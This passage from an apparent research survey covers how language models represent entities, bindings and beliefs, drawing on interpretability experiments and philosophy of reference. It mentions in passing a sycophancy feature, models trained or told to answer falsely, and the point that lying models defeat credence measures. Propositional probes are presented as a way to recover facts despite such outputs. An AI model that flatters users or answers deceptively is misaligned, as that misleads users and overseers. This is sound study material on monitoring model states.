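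These clusters could still be bundles of properties. Sentences about the state of Georgia tend to mention American politics, and sentences about the country tend to mention the Caucasus, so topic alone might separate them. A harder test would use two individuals who share a name and a topic, such as two players with the same surname on one team. Sakata and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores can't detect confusion between two people if the data include only one of them.

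The evidence that clustering affects behaviour is modest. When Sakata and colleagues asked Llama-2 7B for facts about organisations under their various names, the most common answer made up 71% of answers when an organisation's names were similar and 39% when they were dissimilar. In Llama-2 13B, they patched the activation for, say, San Diego into a question about whether "X" was San Diego or San Francisco. The model's answer was correct about 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but accuracy correlated at only 0.18 with how well the clusters were separated.

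A state may also carry a name without identifying its bearer. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) trained a prompt that made the model write out a whole name from only the activation at the name's last token. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, compared with 9% for arbitrary three-token strings in a control run on one of them. But if the original text said "NYC", the answer "New York City" counted as a failure. That scoring suits a test of whether the state preserves a name, but a test of whether it identifies the city should count both answers as correct.

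### From a description to a name

A text can also refer to something without naming it, as "the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands" does with France. In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested whether language models identify such unstated intermediate entities internally. That same year, Biran and colleagues found that models identified the intermediate entity in early layers but took the second step, here from France to Paris, much later. Copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the cases a model had answered wrongly, presumably because this left more layers for the second step.

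*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, November 2026) summarises this history and tests whether a description without a name produces a state that predicts the name. The study used 200 common nouns for concrete objects and three small models: Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini. Each prompt described an object and ended with "This object is called". For a description of an umbrella, for example, the study compared the activation at "called" with the model's activation for "umbrella" and for ten other names that were about as familiar to the model.

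The score was the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right name is closest, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. In the best layers, the average score was between 0.73 and 0.91 for every model and every kind of description, compared with 0.27 by chance. Reading next-word predictions directly from the same activations gave lower scores in the middle layers, so the state was not merely a prediction of the next word.

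Patching gave a less clear result. The study copied activations from the run with the description into a run without it and measured the rise in the name's log probability. A rise of 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The table shows the ranges across the three models for one set of descriptions. The first two rows compare patching at the last position with patching in activations from other descriptions.

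| Comparison | Halfway through the network | Three quarters through |
|---|---|---|
| With descriptions of unrelated objects | 0.06 to 0.15 | 4.58 to 13.11 |
| With the description of a similar object | none above zero | 0.70 to 4.28 |

Copying the activations at every word of the description had much larger effects at the halfway point, at least 6.79 compared with unrelated descriptions. But this is nearly the same as giving the model the description itself, as Cárdenas Piepereit acknowledges. A third method inserted the activation into a separate prompt to see whether the model would name the object, and the results stayed near chance. The evidence that the middle layers contain a state that predicts the name therefore comes mainly from similarity.

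In Phi-3-mini, copying the whole description's activations three quarters of the way through the model helped hardly more than copying those of a similar object. The information specific to the object had probably already moved from the description to the last position, since the table shows that this position distinguished the object from a similar one by 4.28 at the same depth. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests instead that the description's state at that depth may reflect the object's category.

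Cárdenas Piepereit also tested whether a model's states were less consistent between a description and its paraphrase when the model could pick out the right description of an object but could not name it. In SmolLM2, consistency was lower for these objects than for objects the model could name (0.78 against 0.93), but this difference did not hold in all robustness checks. In Phi-3-mini, consistency was not lower (0.87 against 0.83), and Qwen2 had too few suitable pairs to tell.

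These names are all common nouns. A state that predicts "umbrella" is at most about a kind of object, and a bundle of properties may be enough to identify a kind. The older work on intermediate entities is closer to the question about individuals, because France is a particular country.

### Labels that keep individuals apart

A model that reads about Rex and Bruno must also track which dog did what. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* using short stories. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer that Bob lives in Bangkok, the model must connect Bob with Thailand, and only the story provides that connection.

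Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model marks each name and its attribute with a matching binding identifier. If we number the pairs *k* = 0, 1 and so on, the activation at a name *e* is roughly *f*(*e*) + *b*(*k*), and the activation at an attribute *a* is roughly *g*(*a*) + *c*(*k*). The vectors *b*(*k*) and *c*(*k*) depend only on the pair's number. When asked where Bob lives, the model selects the country whose identifier matches Bob's.

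They estimated the difference *b*(1) − *b*(0) by averaging over many stories. Adding it to Alice's activation and subtracting it from Bob's exchanges their identifiers. They did the same for the countries, using the corresponding difference for *c*. The table gives the accuracy of a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, counting an answer as correct if it matches the original story.

| Identifiers exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
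|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Between the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Between the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

After a single exchange, the model placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. After both exchanges, the identifiers for Alice and France matched again, and the model returned to its original answers. Random vectors had almost no effect. Feng and Steinhardt found such identifiers in every sufficiently large model of the two families they studied, and identifiers from one task also worked in others.

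Paperno compares these identifiers to the linguist Irene Heim's file cards. On Heim's account, a listener opens a new card for each individual a text introduces and records on it what the text says about that individual. The comparison fits because *b*(0) distinguishes Alice from Bob without describing her, which is what a model needs to keep two identical dogs apart. For the same reason, it can't pick her out in the world. If another story begins with Carol, she gets the identifier that Alice had, whether or not Carol ever existed.

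An identifier might still express a property, such as being in the first pair. Feng and Steinhardt moved the activations to other positions in the text and the answers hardly changed, so the model was not matching names to countries by their current positions. But an identifier could still encode the order in which the model first processed the pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested the role of order in longer lists.

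For example, in one prompt Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In another, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the activation at the last position of the second prompt into the first. The new answer depends on how that activation picks out the food.

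| What the copied activation carries | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| The second pair in the list | jam |
| Whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| A direct pointer to "pie" | pie |

In Gemma-2-2B, with 20 groups in the list, order determined the answer when the copied activation came from a question about the first or last group. For groups in the middle of the list, it did so only about 20% of the time, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the one that order would have selected. A formula combining all three mechanisms predicted the next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

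When nobody intervenes, all three mechanisms lead to the same food, so "the second food in the list" and "the food that Ann loves" are two ways of picking out one thing. Othello-GPT was not evidence of this, because the network represented ownership as a property of a square. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' models come closer to Frege's case, although they pick out an item in the prompt and not a planet.

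### Moving an object and reversing the question

In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) tried to separate what a model represents about an object from how a question describes it. Their questions concern a target object to locate and a second object, the anchor, to compare it with. They call the anchor the "reference", a use unrelated to Frege's. They reversed the correct answer in two ways.

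| Version | Scene | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | circle left of square | Is the circle left or right of the square? | left |
| Objects exchange places | circle right of square | Is the circle left or right of the square? | right |
| Question reversed | circle left of square | Is the square left or right of the circle? | right |

A model can answer many single questions correctly and still fail these paired tests. One version of LLaVA-1.6, a vision–language model, answered 88.9% of questions about photographs correctly. But it got both questions right in only 78.3% of pairs where the objects swapped places and 81.0% of pairs where the question was reversed. Two language models scored 50% on synthetic scenes by nearly always answering "left" or "above", and never got both questions in a pair right.

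For the internal experiments, Song and colleagues used three vision–language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. To find how a model represents location, they took its activation at each object's mention in the question and subtracted the average activation for objects of the same kind, such as red circles. They then averaged these differences across all objects in the same location to get one vector for "left", one for "right", and so on.

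They then swapped the location vectors of the target and the anchor, leaving the scene and the question unchanged. For instance, if the circle was on the left, they added a multiple of the "right" vector minus the "left" vector at the word "circle". The table shows how often the swap, made at the most effective layer, reversed the model's preferred answer. The last row is for the language model on which each vision–language model was built.

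| Input | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 75.0% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Text description of the scene | 53.6% | 87.0% | 82.3% |
| The same text, underlying language model | 47.4% | 65.1% | 46.4% |

Random vectors and vectors for the wrong axis had much weaker effects. The location vectors also depend on the scene. When Song and colleagues replaced the activations for the whole picture with those for a picture in which the objects had swapped places, the location information at the words in the question shifted too. Averaged over all layers, this reversed 51% to 69% of answers.

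They found a separate direction for an object's role in the question by subtracting the object's activation as anchor from its activation as target, then averaging over many objects. Half the questions named the target first and half named the anchor first, so the direction doesn't simply follow word order. Shifting both objects' activations along this direction, each toward the opposite role, reduced the model's preference for the correct answer more than shifting them along random directions did. This is weaker evidence than the reversals above, because the preference can fall without the answer changing.

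When Song and colleagues instead strengthened the roles, performance on photographs improved, even though they had estimated the direction from synthetic scenes. The share of reversed pairs with both answers correct rose in all nine combinations of model and input, in one case from 57.8% to 65.7%. Accuracy on single questions rose in eight of the nine.

The scenes in the main experiments had only two or three objects at fixed grid positions, and the questions covered only left, right, above and below. The patching experiments that traced information through the layers used only pairs the model had answered correctly, so they provide little evidence about why models fail.

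### Reference and sense, or location and role?

Paperno interprets the location vector as a property of the referent because it changes with the scene and stays the same when the question is reversed. He interprets the role direction as part of the sense because it changes with the question and stays the same when the objects move. On this reading, the experiment shows that Frege's sense and reference are separable inside a model.

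The location vector isn't specific to any object, however. Song and colleagues removed what was distinctive about red circles and averaged over everything on the left, so the vector applies equally to a circle in one scene and a triangle in another. Paperno calls it a property of the referent, and a property that any object can gain or lose doesn't identify the object that has it. A state about a particular circle would have to remain about that circle when it moved to the right, but the location vector would change.

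The role direction fits Frege's notion of sense even less well. Both versions of the question refer to the circle as "the circle", and only its place in the relation changes. Similarly, the name "Anna" has the same sense in "Anna chased Rex" and "Rex chased Anna", although Anna's role differs. The role could be treated as part of the sense of the whole question, but the case would still differ from Frege's puzzle, which was about expressions with the same reference. Reversing the question changes the correct answer, so the reference does not stay the same.

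The experiment therefore separates an object's location from its role in a comparison. This is informative because a model could have stored only the combination of the two. However, location and role are both properties of objects in a broad sense.

Paperno also proposes an experiment that comes closer to Frege. The model has to complete "The blue square is to the right of", and the target is always the same red circle in the same place, while a third object changes. If the third object is a triangle, "the circle" is enough to identify the target, but if it is a blue circle, the model has to write "the red circle". Researchers could look for a state that stays the same across the two scenes and another that changes with the description. They could also check which appears in earlier layers, since a model might choose the referent first, the description first, or both together.

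### Contexts in which names can't be swapped

"He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are true in the same circumstances. In a report of what someone believes or wants, swapping two such expressions can change whether the report is true, as the case of Lois Lane and Superman showed. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, give the example of a woman who wants to have dinner with her neighbour, Yuri Gagarin, but dislikes space travel and doesn't know that he has been to space. It seems false that she wants to have dinner with the first person in space, even though that person is Gagarin.

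Contexts that philosophers call referentially opaque can help test whether a model represents more than the referent. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL and BERT-large pairs of sentences that were identical except that one used a name and the other a description. They used only names and descriptions that the model could already connect when prompted. They then tested whether a probe could predict from the activations whether the two sentences were equivalent.

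The probe scored 100% on simple sentences, but it could have done so by detecting the verb. Pairs with "speaks" were always equivalent and pairs with "wants" never were, so this is another case of aliasing. To remove the shortcut, Wu and colleagues joined two clauses, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin". Replacing "Lao" with its description produces an equivalent sentence, but replacing "Yuri Gagarin" doesn't, although both pairs contain the same verbs. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large, close to the 50% expected by chance.

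The failure is weak evidence even about these two models. Wu and colleagues used one vector from a single position in each sentence, and the relevant information might have been elsewhere. In their experiments with an artificial logical language, a probe with access to every position sometimes succeeded where a simpler one failed. Both models are tiny by current standards, with 1.5 billion and 340 million parameters, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

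An intervention would test the use of aspects more directly. A researcher could find the part of the activation that differs between "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space" and swap it in both kinds of context. If the model uses that part as a sense, the swap should affect what the model infers from "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" but not its inference from "He met Yuri Gagarin" to "He met the first person in space."

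### Reference through the history of a word

The evidence so far has come from inside networks or from their answers, but Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the speaker. In their example, Luke reads a one-sentence article stating that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and repeats the sentence in a text message. Luke knows nothing else about Peano, and the sentence is false, because Gödel proved the result. Luke's message is still about Peano, because his use of the name goes back through other people's uses to Peano himself. Ants that happened to trace the same letters in the sand would not have said anything, because their marks would have no such history.

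Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that language models may be in Luke's position. The models' training data consist of words that people used to refer to things, so "Peano" in a model's output also has a history that leads back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen also support this with Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water". But the word refers to H₂O here and to XYZ on Twin Earth, and the obvious difference is which liquid is part of the word's history.

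Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history is not enough for reference. Saul Kripke, whose account Mandelkern and Linzen rely on, thought that people who learn a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Luke presumably has this intention, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model can have it. They would need to show either that it can or that reference doesn't require such an intention.

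Ostertag also argues that a word's history leaves too many candidates for its referent. The history of "water" involves H₂O and not XYZ, which explains why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ. But wherever there was H₂O there was also oxygen, so the history doesn't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Appealing to the fact that chemists don't call pure oxygen "water" requires explaining which of their uses count, since they also call impure drinking water "water". The same difficulty affects names of individuals. When Anna named her dog, his head and his fur were there too, so something has to make "Rex" the name of the whole dog.

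Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that the argument covers only names and words for natural kinds. It is hard to say what object "democracy" traces back to, or what place a model's "here" refers to. They also hold that only people refer, which would undermine the argument even for names. This fits poorly with their point that we can call a generated biography of Peano true or false only if "Peano" in the text refers to him. They could reply that readers supply the reference, but they also worry about leaving truth entirely to readers' interpretations.

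Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is about words in a model's output. It could plausibly be extended to an activation that a model computes from the name "Peano", since the activation might inherit the name's reference. The extension is less clear for an activation computed from a description. "The first person in space" refers to Gagarin because he fits the description, which doesn't require any earlier use of his name.

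If history does matter, then, as in the Swampman case, a model's internal structure alone doesn't determine what its states refer to. Suppose developers on Twin Earth trained a model on text that matched ours letter for letter, using the same procedure and random numbers. The two models would have identical weights, but the state for "water" would refer to H₂O in our model and XYZ in theirs.

Researchers can examine a network to find out how many individuals it distinguishes. Suppose the training data mention two chemists called John Smith, and a model's activations for both form a single cluster and lead to the same answers. The history of that state leads back to both men, so we can't use it to determine which one the state is about. The state may refer to neither in particular, and researchers need evidence from inside the model to discover that it has merged them.

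## From properties to propositions and beliefs

Suppose one feature in a language model represents Paris and another represents being a capital. Both may be active when the model reads "Paris is a capital", but also when it reads "Paris is not a capital", "Is Paris a capital?" or "Anna flew from Paris to the capital of Peru". A list of the active features could be the same for all four sentences, so the list alone doesn't show that the model represents Paris as a capital, let alone believes that it is one.

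### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

A concept, such as Paris or capital, picks out a thing or a category. Unlike a proposition, such as that Paris is a capital, it is neither true nor false. On one standard view, propositions consist of concepts in a certain structure, which is why "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" differ although they share all their concepts. A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing that it will rain, wanting it to rain, supposing for the sake of argument that it will, or having a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.25 that it will.

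In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) argues that interpretability researchers need all three levels. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know whether the system believes a proposition or has it as a goal, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that aims to start a war.

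Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given time from those that are only available, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that a network's active attitudes would be in its activations and its available ones in its weights, so a feature found in activations is at most evidence about active attitudes.

If attitudes require a mind, a network may not have any. Chalmers therefore allows "generalized" attitudes that don't require one. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

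### Logging a system's attitudes

Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. In his chess example, the log contains the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A complete log is impossible, since anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. The log could instead include only active attitudes or the most important ones. Ideally, it would also show which attitudes were reasons for others and which mechanisms produced them.

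To fill in such a log, a researcher needs a theory of content. Chalmers relies on two principles that most theories share in some form: a state's content depends on what it carries information about and on how the system uses it. He thinks the first principle works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that the second works better for those concepts but leaves many contents indeterminate. He accepts that nobody has a complete theory but expects partial ones to be enough for some systems. Until an adequate theory is available, a log entry will be as ambiguous as the representations it is based on. If a direction could represent either dogs or furry shapes, the entry "there is a dog in the picture" might only mean that there is a furry shape in the picture.

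He judges four existing methods against this aim.

| Method | What it could contribute to a log | Main limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | The location of a particular fact | One chosen fact at a time; fragile |
| Probes | Whether a chosen proposition holds in a small, artificial world | Need known answers for training; don't obviously extend to goals |
| Sparse autoencoders | An open-ended list of active features | Mostly concepts, not propositions |
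| Chain of thought (reasoning that a model writes out) | Whole propositions in ordinary language, sometimes with goals | Often inaccurate and incomplete |

In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the activations for a phrase such as "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer completes the sentence with "Paris". They then restore the original activations one layer at a time to find which layer brings the answer back. They can alter that layer's weights to make the model place the tower in Rome and advise tourists to fly there. Yet the altered model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed the tower was in Rome could presumably do both, so the alteration seems to change something narrower than a belief.

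Sparse autoencoders are the most open-ended of the four methods, because nobody has to choose the features in advance. But Chalmers notes that some of the features may not be concepts. Templeton and colleagues reported a feature for sycophancy, for instance, and a model can flatter people without having the concept of flattery. Chalmers suggests combining sparse autoencoders with a method for detecting which concepts belong together.

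### Propositional probes

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) develops such a method for Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. The aim is, for example, to recover LivesIn(Greg, Italy) and LivesIn(Laura, Peru) from the model's activations on the text "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru."

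A name probe first runs on the activation at every token. It has one direction for each name on a fixed list. Each direction is the average activation for that name minus the average over all names. The probe outputs the name whose direction has the highest dot product with the activation, or nothing if every dot product is below a threshold. Here it outputs Greg and Laura. A country probe works the same way and outputs Italy and Peru.

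The method then matches each country to a name. It uses the binding identifiers that Feng and Steinhardt had found earlier, which mark a name and its attribute as belonging together. For each country, it computes a binding score with each name and picks the name with the highest score. If Italy scores higher with Greg than with Laura, it pairs Italy with Greg. Finally, it adds the predicate "LivesIn" because Italy is on the list of countries, and in this data a person's country is always where they live.

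The binding score is *d*(*s*, *t*) = *Z*ₛᵀ*US*²*U*ᵀ*Z*ₜ, where *Z*ₛ and *Z*ₜ are the activations at two tokens, *U* contains 50 directions and *S* gives their weights. To find these directions, Feng and colleagues took texts about two people and removed the difference between the identifiers, which reduced the model's answers about who lived where to chance. They then looked for pairs of small changes, *x* to the name's activation and *y* to the country's, that together restored the right answer. If *F*(*x*, *y*) is the average probability of the right answer, the matrix of second derivatives ∇ₓ∇ᵧ*F* shows which pairs do this, and *U* and *S* come from its singular value decomposition. Swapping the part of the activations along these directions between two people made the model swap their countries, even in texts about three people.

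The method requires a lot of supervision. Feng and colleagues trained the probes for names, countries, foods and occupations on texts built from templates with known facts. Each probe could choose only from a list of 14 to 60 values. The labels specified which values occurred in a text but not at which token, so the researchers used gradients to estimate where the information was. They also needed questions with known answers to find the binding directions.

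They tested the probes on texts that each gave three facts about two people. The table shows the Jaccard index, which is the number of facts in both the decoded set and the true set, divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Test | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories translated into Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
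| Short stories, with the instruction "Always answer the opposite" | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, after training the model to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding directions with random ones, the score on templates fell from 0.99 to 0.33. Getting every name and attribute right but only half the pairings gives a score of 0.33, since three correct facts and three wrong ones give 3/9. The difference between the two scores measures what binding adds to a list of concepts.

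The probes recovered all six facts in only 55% of the stories and 9% of the Spanish ones in the last row. When the text had three people, the binding score didn't clearly separate the second from the third. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) takes a more direct approach by learning a matrix that uses the activation at a word such as "female" to predict which person the word describes.

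A more basic limitation is that no step of the method decodes "lives in". Given "Greg has never lived in Italy", it could still return LivesIn(Greg, Italy), because it has no means of detecting "never". It establishes that Greg and Italy are paired, which is more than detecting two separate concepts but less than decoding a proposition.

It also leaves open whether the model believes the decoded propositions. Feng and colleagues describe them as the model's beliefs about the passage, and the last two rows show that they can differ from its answers. But the activations might only record what the text states. A reader of a novel in which Greg lives in Italy needs such a record to follow the story, even though the reader doesn't believe that Greg exists.

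A log would also have to stay up to date, and the model may not keep all the current information in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested texts in which objects move in and out of seven boxes. Its probes indicated that Llama-3.1-70B doesn't consistently encode the contents of all the boxes in the activation at the last token. The model might instead work out a box's contents only when a question requires it.

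### Four standards for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that an internal state would need to meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Such a state would mark sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable, and the model would use it to determine its output.

Accuracy requires decoded beliefs to be mostly true on subjects the model should know, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain its success. Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes failed this standard once the test included negated sentences. The probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they had some training on other negations. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model trained on much of the internet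 should reasonably believe. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, but they often most want to know what a model believes about unsettled ones.

Coherence requires that the beliefs be roughly consistent, extend to combinations such as "*p* and *q*", and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. A state would fail if it gave a probability of 0.9 to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and 0.3 to "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. But coherence alone is too weak, because a state that tracked what is true in a consistent work of fiction would also pass.

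Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. A direction that separated true from false statements about numbers but not about cities would not meet this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence that models lack uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction seemed to differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Bürger and colleagues found a general truth direction, which weakens this evidence further.

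The standard of use resembles Harding's criterion. Suppose a model correctly tells a customer that a $50 record player is cheaper than a $75 one, and a researcher then shifts the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood. If the model now says the $75 one is cheaper, this is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. If no such shift ever affected its answers, the state would not meet the standard. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but say different things.

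Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four standards as matters of degree. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, but they are coherent enough to explain what people do. A model might have one truth direction for all subjects, a different one for each narrow topic, or something in between. The better a state meets the standards, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

Uniformity also depends on the available methods. Marks and Tegmark found that probes worked better at later layers for more complex sentences, so a method that chose the layer for each sentence might find uniformity that a single-layer probe would miss. A state could then become more belief-like because researchers had built a better probe, without any change in the model. This makes sense if the standards measure how useful it is for us to attribute beliefs, as Herrmann and Levinstein intend, but it is odd if they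 are meant to determine whether the model has beliefs.

### Do language models have beliefs?

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have states with content on every leading theory they consider. They draw on evidence from information, structure, training and interventions, and also argue that some networks reason with their states. In one experiment, Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples, then learned a general method that places numbers on a circle and adds them there.

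But Goldstein and Levinstein don't conclude that language models have beliefs, because they think beliefs also require stable dispositions to act, yet a small change in a prompt can change a model's behaviour considerably. They offer two possible replies to this objection. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or one underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied behaviour. They consider the evidence inconclusive.

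In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) give a different reason for caution, that something can carry information about a fact without believing it. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow has no beliefs about them. This example alone doesn't refute Goldstein and Levinstein, who require much more than carrying information. Hofweber and colleagues therefore grant that a model's states represent the world and ask what else a belief needs.

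They answer that a belief is defective if it is false. It is a mistake to believe falsely that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, but not to imagine it. They argue that the states of a model trained only to predict text have a different standard of correctness. If a simplified, false picture of the world predicted the text best, the states that made up this picture would be doing what they were supposed to do. Such a model could therefore represent the world without believing anything. Truth could become part of the standard through further training that rewards truthfulness, input from a camera, or a training set chosen for its truth.

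Herrmann and Levinstein reject a similar argument on the grounds that humans track the truth about many things even though evolution selected us for reproductive success. Hofweber and colleagues can reply that tracking the truth isn't the same as having truth as a standard. But they would need to explain how human states acquired that standard from a process that rewarded reproduction, and why the states of a model trained for prediction couldn't acquire it too.

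For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring credence from the probabilities of the model's answers to "Is it the case that *p*?" If *A* is the total probability of all ways of saying yes and *D* is the total probability of all ways of saying no, the credence in *p* is *A*/(*A* + *D*). With *A* = 0.6 and *D* = 0.2, the credence is 0.75. They note that this won't work for models that have learned to lie.

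A single question also can't show whether the belief is stable. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this by asking models for 16 different responses to each case. The cases concerned whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which condition in a social science experiment gave the higher result. They asked for a probability in some prompts, and for a decision or a bet at stated odds in others.

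Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has a single degree of belief, *z*, between 0 and 1. They modeled the probability of choosing the first of two options as logit Pr = *a* + *b* logit *z*, where logit *z* = log(*z*/(1 − *z*)) and *a* and *b* are constants for each prompt. They inferred *z* from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions correctly ordered about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, and using a second number alongside *z* didn't detectably help.

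This is good evidence against the worry about instability, at least for capable models and questions of this kind. It also gives some support to attributing beliefs to individual conversations, since the inferred beliefs changed as a model reasoned. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough, so on their view the result comes close to showing that these models have beliefs. Representationalists also require an internal state that plays the right role, which the result doesn't establish because Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from outputs alone. Researchers could look for a direction in the activations that matches *z*, then change the activation along it and check whether all 16 responses shift together.

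## Where content descriptions fail for sub-symbolic networks

Some philosophers and interpretability researchers doubt that words can capture much of what a network computes. They may mean that the content of an internal state matches no ordinary human concept, or that it is indeterminate, so that incompatible descriptions fit it equally well. They may also mean that the state has no content and is only one of the causes of the output. An argument for one of these conclusions need not support the others.

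### Units below the level of concepts

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) gives the classic account of sub-symbolic computation. Connectionism is research on neural networks as models of the mind. Smolensky proposed that a concept such as coffee corresponds to a pattern over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns. The traditional view was that intuition, like conscious reasoning, applies rules to symbols that mean roughly what words mean. On Smolensky's account, a complete, formal and precise description would generally be feasible only at the level of units, and any description in terms of concepts would be incomplete, informal or approximate.

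He based this on a trade-off between complicated operations and complicated meanings. A symbolic program performs complicated operations on its symbols, so their meanings can be simple. A network's basic operation is little more than a weighted sum, so its power has to come from more complicated meanings. In a 1986 model that turned English verbs into their past tenses, for example, one unit might stand for "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". This content is precise, but nobody consciously thinks in such terms when changing "go" to "went".

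Smolensky's best-known example uses the philosopher Zenon Pylyshyn's suggestion that a network's representation of coffee is its pattern for a cup with coffee minus its pattern for a cup without coffee. The remainder might include hot liquid, a burnt smell, brown liquid with curved sides, and brown liquid touching porcelain. But the curved sides and the porcelain come from the cup. If we start with a can, a tree or a man with coffee, we get a different remainder each time. Smolensky concluded that there is no single pattern for coffee, only a family of patterns that overlap enough to have similar effects.

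Researchers still use this subtraction when they build a direction from pairs of contrasting prompts. Averaging over many contexts keeps what the coffee patterns share and discards the rest, which later layers may also use. The amount of information lost varies from case to case. The component for "mine" that Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg found in Othello-GPT works in combination with all 64 squares, so it depends on context much less than Smolensky's coffee pattern does.

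Some descriptions in terms of concepts are also accurate only under certain conditions. Smolensky describes a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. If the problem is well posed and the network has unlimited time, it always gives the right answer, as though it contained Ohm's law. If the question contains contradictions, the network satisfies as many constraints as it can and may violate the law. "The network knows Ohm's law" therefore describes its behaviour well in the ideal case but is misleading otherwise.

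Smolensky also thought that when a network fails at its goal, we can't in general trace the failure to any particular state. This is a greater threat to content, because a state that can never be wrong by itself hardly represents anything by itself. Harding's correct intervention partly answers this problem. If changing what one activation represents about the word "waltzes" repairs the output, we have good reason to locate the error in that activation. Smolensky's claim still applies to failures that no such local change repairs.

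### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn replied by pointing out that sub-symbolic states still have content. The units in Smolensky's examples represent things such as hot liquid, so his theory only slices representations "thinner" than theories based on ordinary concepts do. They added that traditional theories of speech, vision and word meaning had long used such fine-grained features. The coffee example therefore counts against describing states in everyday concepts, but it doesn't show that they lack content.

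Their main objection concerned structure. Suppose two machines infer A from "A and B". The symbolic machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. This rule depends on the expression "A and B" containing "A". The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B", which activates another node labelled "A". Only the label has parts. Swapping or removing the labels would not change how the machine runs, and the same is true of the labels researchers give to sparse features.

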